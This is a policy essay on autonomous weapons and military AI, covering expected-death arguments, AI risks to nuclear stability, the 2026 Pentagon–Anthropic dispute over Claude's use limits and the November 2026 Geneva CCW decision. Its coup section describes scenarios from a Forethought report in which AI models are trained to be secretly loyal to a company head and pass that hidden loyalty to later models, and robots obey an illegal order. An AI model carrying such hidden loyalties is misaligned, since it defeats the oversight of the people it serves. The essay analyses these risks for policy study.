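Aguirre tried to answer the question by comparing expected deaths. Suppose that replacing soldiers with machines saves N lives but raises the probability of a catastrophic war from p to q, and that such a war would kill M people. The expected number of deaths is N + pM with human soldiers and qM with machines. The machines cause more deaths overall when (q − p) × M is greater than N.

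The post instead gives the difference as (q − p) × (M − N), which does not follow from its premises. If the machines left the risk of war unchanged, so that q equalled p, this formula would show no benefit from them, even though they had saved N people. It also makes any increase in risk, however small, look like a net loss. The mistake does not ruin the argument, because M is so much larger than N, but the correct formula shows how large the increase in risk must be to outweigh the lives saved.

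Bogosian estimated that about 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, and that if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save roughly 650,000 lives over 30 years. Aguirre estimated that a large nuclear war would kill between 1 and 7 billion people in the first year, and cited estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the probability of such a war over the next few decades.

With the middle values Bogosian suggested, 4 billion deaths and a probability of 10%, the expected toll is 400 million deaths. A relative increase in risk of about 0.16%, from 10% to about 10.016%, would then cancel out the lives the machines save. At the bottom of both ranges, 1 billion deaths and a probability of 0.5%, the expected toll is 5 million, and the risk would have to rise by about 13%, from 0.5% to roughly 0.565%, before the machines did more harm than good.

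Aguirre's example was a 10% relative increase, which would mean the machines did far more harm than good in the first case and slightly more good than harm in the second. But he had no evidence for the 10%, and Bogosian, who thought it too pessimistic, had none for a lower figure. Nobody has measured how autonomous weapons affect the chance of nuclear war, or even shown whether they raise or lower it. Published estimates of the chance itself differ by a factor of 40, so an effect of 0.16% would be impossible to detect. The calculation shows that escalation, if it happens at all, matters far more than soldiers' lives, but it cannot show that a ban would help. Bogosian came to agree that escalation was much more important than some of the direct effects.

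Aguirre's proposed ban also fits this argument poorly. His most worrying scenario involves machines attacking other machines, but the weapons he most wants to prohibit are those that attack people. For other weapons, he suggests agreements on human control, tracking and attribution. His case about nuclear war depends heavily on these less developed proposals.

### AI around nuclear weapons

If nuclear war dominates the expected deaths, the most dangerous military AI may not be an autonomous weapon at all. That is roughly what Maas and colleagues concluded. They described six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely:

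- A state could let AI authorise launches or choose nuclear targets.
- AI could speed up a crisis and leave leaders less time to think.
- AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces rely on, such as electricity grids.
- False or distorted information could mislead the people deciding whether to launch.
- Attackers could use AI to break into nuclear command systems.
- AI could help one country find another's nuclear submarines, which would make a surprise first strike more tempting.

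They knew of no state that had automated its launch decisions, and senior American defence officials had ruled it out. Of the six, only the first comes close to the systems Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit. A country could fully obey the campaign's treaty and still do most of the others.

In Founders Pledge's 2022 *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, Christian Ruhl recommended that philanthropists focus on nuclear stability and on the few states most likely to use the weapons, rather than on a legally binding ban. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, later said it had funded talks between the United States and China on AI before presidents Biden and Xi publicly agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. It is hard to know how much the talks contributed, but the agreement covers the first danger on the list and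 required only two governments to agree, rather than a consensus of 128.

### Each side calls the other's issue a distraction

Bogosian wanted advocates to compare autonomous weapons with other military technologies, such as hypersonic missiles and AI-enabled cyberweapons, before spending more effort on them. Turchin describes a stronger view among some AI safety researchers, that the weapons distract from superintelligence, and cites Bogosian's 2017 post as an example. But the post makes the narrower point that a superintelligent system would have many other ways to seize resources, so keeping robots out of armies would hardly slow it down.

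Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that AGI gets too much attention. They write that autonomous weapons have recently received comparatively little, although the danger requires fewer assumptions about future technology and no superhuman AI. Their introduction cites Bengio and the Future of Life Institute as examples of the more popular worries, which include rogue AGI, but both had been warning about autonomous weapons for years.

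Neither complaint comes with evidence that one cause takes money or attention from the other. The institute has worked on both, which suggests they can coexist, though it now gives weapons much less attention. Superintelligence could, almost by definition, kill more people than autonomous weapons. But a donor also has to consider how likely each disaster is and whether a campaign can change anything, and the two sides were mostly guessing about both.

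### Who commands the machines

Bogosian suggested that critics should worry less about accidents and moral dilemmas, and more about who would control autonomous weapons in a domestic power struggle. Machines built to obey the leader would keep defending the government, whereas soldiers have often brought governments down by refusing to defend them. He cited the 2018 revolutions in Sudan and Armenia, which members of the armed forces helped by turning against the government, and Bolivia in 2019, where the police and army made President Evo Morales step down.

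He thought machines might follow the law more faithfully than soldiers, and that they would not loot or rape. But he also saw a real risk of severe autocracy, and he supported a rule that autonomous weapons must never target their own country's people. When a commenter pressed him, he accepted that democracies would be less willing to use such weapons for policing, so the weapons would mostly make bad governments more stable.

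Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) extends the same idea to much more capable AI. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who could abandon them. If machines take over those jobs, one person could hold power without anyone's support. In one of the report's scenarios, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers as tensions with a rival grow. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots follow an illegal order that makes a coup possible.

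The head of an AI company might also train its models to be secretly loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to later ones, including the software in military robots. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the rest of the army stayed out. All these scenarios assume AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as strategy and cyberattack. They are illustrations, with no estimate of how likely they are.

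The scenarios could happen even if alignment succeeds, since a robot army that does exactly what one person wants is aligned with that person and under control. The campaign's ban on weapons that target people would help, because a plotter cannot seize robots that the army never bought. It would be less useful against a leader who had already decided to break the law, and a protocol to the CCW might not apply to a coup or a crackdown that falls short of armed conflict.

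Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. The campaign's proposed rules cover how well a user controls each weapon but don't limit how many weapons one person may command.

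## Two tests in 2026: Anthropic's refusal and the Geneva conference

In 2025 the Pentagon hired Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI to supply AI models. This gave it several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, but it still relied heavily on Anthropic. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues noted in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that Anthropic's Claude was the only model running on a number of classified systems. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which has long marketed itself as a safety-first company, fell out over what the military could do with Claude.

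### From the ultimatum to the courts

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of how the dispute began. The Pentagon had used Claude since March 2025 under terms that limited its use in lethal autonomous warfare and in the mass surveillance of Americans. That September, the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but kept those two.

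In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the wording. Officials threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation usually kept for foreign adversaries, and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to get wider powers over its products. Amodei refused on 26 February. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other treated it as essential to national security.

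*AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (Ford, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in the two uses Anthropic was refusing, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But he would not let any company dictate terms to the military. If he was sincere, the dispute was less about killer robots than about who gets to rule them out. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) gives a reason to doubt him, which is that a Pentagon memo from January had apparently dropped the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

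On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI signed its own contract within hours, according to *The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots. Europe must respond* (Goutbeek, 2026). Human Rights Watch reported that OpenAI had accepted "any lawful use". Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

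Anthropic is challenging two parallel designations in separate courts, which have reached opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled against the government. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its built-in restrictions and the contract dispute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

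Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's ruling and the Washington designation both stand.

The Pentagon also worried about control, and in March it gave its reasons in a memorandum that called Anthropic a "hostile party". Anthropic answered that it cannot alter Claude or shut it down once the model runs on classified systems. By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon then argued that the company could still change each new version before deployment. An army that relies on a trained model depends on whoever trained it, though neither movement usually means this by human control. The secretly loyal models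 that Forethought describes exploit the same dependence, but Anthropic had put its restrictions in a contract where everyone could read them.

### Reliability or principle

Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for his two refusals. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) His objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" and that the necessary guardrails do not exist yet. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He had offered to help the department with research to make such systems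 more reliable, but it had not accepted.

If the research produced a model that mistook civilians for soldiers less often than trained troops do, and officers supervised it properly, Amodei's stated objection would no longer apply and he would have a reason to supply the weapon. Stop Killer Robots would still want to ban it if it targeted people, because the campaign's policy rules out such weapons however well they work.

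Both grounds for refusal, reliability and principle, have a weakness. Generals can accept an objection about reliability fairly easily, since no army wants weapons that hit its own troops, and testing can partly settle it. But the objection no longer applies once the models are good enough, and somebody has to decide when that is. An objection of principle applies however good the models get, so anyone who holds it must be willing to give up a weapon that might kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. The United States emphasized this possibility in Geneva in November.

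One of Amodei's arguments resembled the campaign's. He wrote that without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. But he seemed to think engineers and officers could eventually provide that oversight.

His restriction was also narrower than the campaign's standard, because it covered only weapons that take humans "out of the loop entirely". Dorsey and colleagues called Anthropic's guardrails "quite minimal". They pointed out that the company might still allow Claude to help choose targets for a person to approve and to help conduct mass surveillance of foreigners. A soldier who approves hundreds of targets Claude suggests without understanding the suggestions might satisfy Anthropic's terms but would fail the test Article 36 set in 2013.

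### How the two movements responded

Human Rights Watch, which sits on the campaign's steering committee, took the decision as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. It urged governments, whose experts were meeting in Geneva that week, to push back and strengthen the draft treaty text. It raised the familiar objections about civilian harm, accountability and bias, which are all problems engineers could try to address, so its argument here was closer to Anthropic's than to the campaign's own policy.

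Stop Killer Robots does not appear to have issued its own statement on the dispute. In June, however, it signed Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), along with Access Now and many others, as CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* records. The statement quotes Amodei on reliability but says the signatories' concerns are "not limited to the errors" of malfunctioning systems. They also object to the speed and scale of AI-assisted killing, even when a human approves each target.

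They were critical of Anthropic. They cited an NBC investigation which found that Claude was playing a role in American and Israeli attacks on Iran, and they called on companies and states to stop supplying AI for military targeting altogether. Amodei's two exceptions do not cover most military targeting work.

But the joint statement's objections are also partly provisional. The signatories wrote that technical fixes could not prevent the harm "at present", and they wanted states to stop exporting AI for non-lethal military decisions only until meaningful human control became possible. This reasoning is closer to Anthropic's than the statement's tone suggests. The campaign's proposed ban on weapons that target people has no such time limit.

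The Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) combined the arguments of both movements. Tegmark called fully autonomous weapons an affront to dignity, and current AI too unpredictable and brittle to be used in them. He argued that even effective weapons of this kind could fuel escalation and spread to terrorists and hostile states. He therefore wanted the United States and the rest of the world to prohibit them, which Amodei had not asked for.

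Tegmark also said that people's safety and rights should not depend on "a company's internal policy". He commended OpenAI and Anthropic for standing up for the principle that AI should never kill without meaningful human control. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon the same day, which supported his point about relying on company policy.

Effective altruists, whose movement funds a good deal of AI safety work, argued about Amodei's statement online. One commenter complained that Anthropic seemed content with mass surveillance of everyone outside the United States. Another was frustrated that the company's critics rarely dealt with the hard trade-offs it faced. A third noticed the difference between Amodei's two reasons and described his position on weapons as "not wrong but early". This commenter expected Anthropic to supply the weapons happily once they worked, and worried that some employees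 who supported the company had not realised this.

Another commenter shared Bogosian's worry that such weapons would keep dictators in power, and thought they would give law-abiding democracies no real advantage in battle. Better engineering does not resolve this objection or the campaign's.

Dorsey and colleagues argued that international rules would work only if developers went along with them, and warned that momentum towards a binding treaty could stall if Anthropic gave way in the dispute. Anthropic did not give way, but the United States still opposed a binding treaty in November.

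### The months before the conference

By then support for a treaty was broad. In 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly. The vote was not binding, but Stop Killer Robots argued that states now agreed on enough to start negotiating, including the basic plan to prohibit some weapons and regulate others.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, had asked for a treaty by 2026. They objected to the weapons on principle, calling them "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Their organisations renewed the appeal in August 2026 and warned that the risks had grown, though PBS (2026) noted that they wanted a mix of bans and restrictions, not a blanket ban. The chair of the Geneva expert talks, Robert in den Bosch, had said in March that states would realistically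 miss the deadline, ThePrint reported.

The experts agreed on a text in September, after three years of work on the elements of a possible instrument. The campaign accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group, listed the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations and Brazil, Ireland and Norway as leading the effort to start them. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members ready to negotiate, and Human Rights Watch (2026) put the number at 70 after the September session.

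Later that month the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Ministers and UN officials called on states to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument at the November conference. The institute, which was set up to prevent human extinction, was now promoting the same demand as the campaign.

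### What states decided in Geneva

In a working paper on 4 November, the United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Its diplomats argued that the law of armed conflict already covers these weapons and that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changed. They also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would bind only the countries that ratified it.

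They added that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that the proper use of autonomy could reduce the risk to civilians. If unreliability is the reason to refuse these weapons, as in Amodei's argument, then evidence that they are more reliable than the alternatives is a reason to build them. A campaigner who relies on Amodei's argument has little answer to this, and has to object on grounds of dignity or of who would control the weapons.

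The American position also casts doubt on the Pentagon's statement in February, when Parnell complained that a company was setting limits on military decisions. Governments would have set the limits in a treaty, but the United States preferred to avoid binding limits there too.

The campaign wanted negotiations, with a fixed time limit, on a binding treaty. Halfway through the conference, it counted 98 states in favor, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Its worldwide count was 130, and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that only about a dozen states were opposed. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, supported the campaign's most distinctive demand, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Anna Hehir, who leads the Future of Life Institute's work on military AI, urged states to use every means "both within and beyond" the CCW, so that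 Russia or a handful of other governments could not hold up progress.

Russia considerably slowed the Geneva conference, which opened on 16 November. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Negotiators then spent hours of the last night on a few words, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). They finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

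All 128 members of the CCW agreed to "launch the elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", as the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots called the decision a "watered-down mandate" and Human Rights Watch called it disappointing, while a diplomat from a country that wants new laws said it "could have been much worse".

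The diplomat was probably right. The United States had wanted five years and a promise that the result would not be binding, but it got two years and no promise. Supporters of a treaty got a deadline and a task, but any one of the 128 governments can still refuse the final text or insist that it remain voluntary.

### Leaders on weapons and on frontier AI

In the same month as the New York forum, heads of state issued a joint statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Frontier models are the most capable AI systems. In the title, "control" means control over the models themselves, as it does among AI safety researchers, whereas the forum was about control over the use of force. The Future of Life Institute published pieces on both the statement and the forum on 28 September. Responding to the statement, the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on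 AI companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Many safety researchers see this as a route to loss of control.

The request in the weapons forum was more precise, specifying the conference, the month and the kind of legal instrument. The institute had welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN a few days earlier for pacing and coordination of advanced AI, but complained that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". On weapons, diplomats already have a shared text and a timetable, which took them more than a decade to reach.

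### Thirteen years as a precedent

Aguirre had hoped that a weapons treaty would be practice for governing AGI. A pessimist can reply that the practice has gone badly. The campaign began in 2013, and Stop Killer Robots (2024) told the CCW's members that their forum had failed to deliver for more than a decade. The countries that have the technology were the most reluctant to accept limits on it, and the consensus rule let them slow everyone else down. Meanwhile, military work on autonomous weapons continued. On 30 September, seven weeks before the conference, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, as Bot Mutiny noted.

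Advanced AI looks harder in most of these respects. Governments expect far more power from it than from drones, so they have more to lose by holding back, and they are unlikely to have 13 years to talk. Even a signed treaty may not last. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because they feel threatened by Russia, and a government that feared losing an AI race might leave an AI treaty too.

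Optimists can point out that the talks gave states that agree on very little else a common text. Thoeni expects the next stage to sort weapons into those that states can forbid and those they can only regulate. No such framework existed in 2013. The United States and Russia could have blocked any decision in November, but they let one through. The talks may also have been slow more because of the CCW than because of AI, since few agreements would move quickly if 128 governments each had a veto. Talks on frontier AI could start with the few countries that build it.

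However, those few countries include the United States, which resisted binding rules in Geneva. Some observers and former military officers already want states to consider negotiating a weapons treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions without the major military powers. Such a treaty could still stigmatise autonomous weapons and bind a hundred countries, but an agreement on frontier AI without the United States would not bind most of the leading developers.
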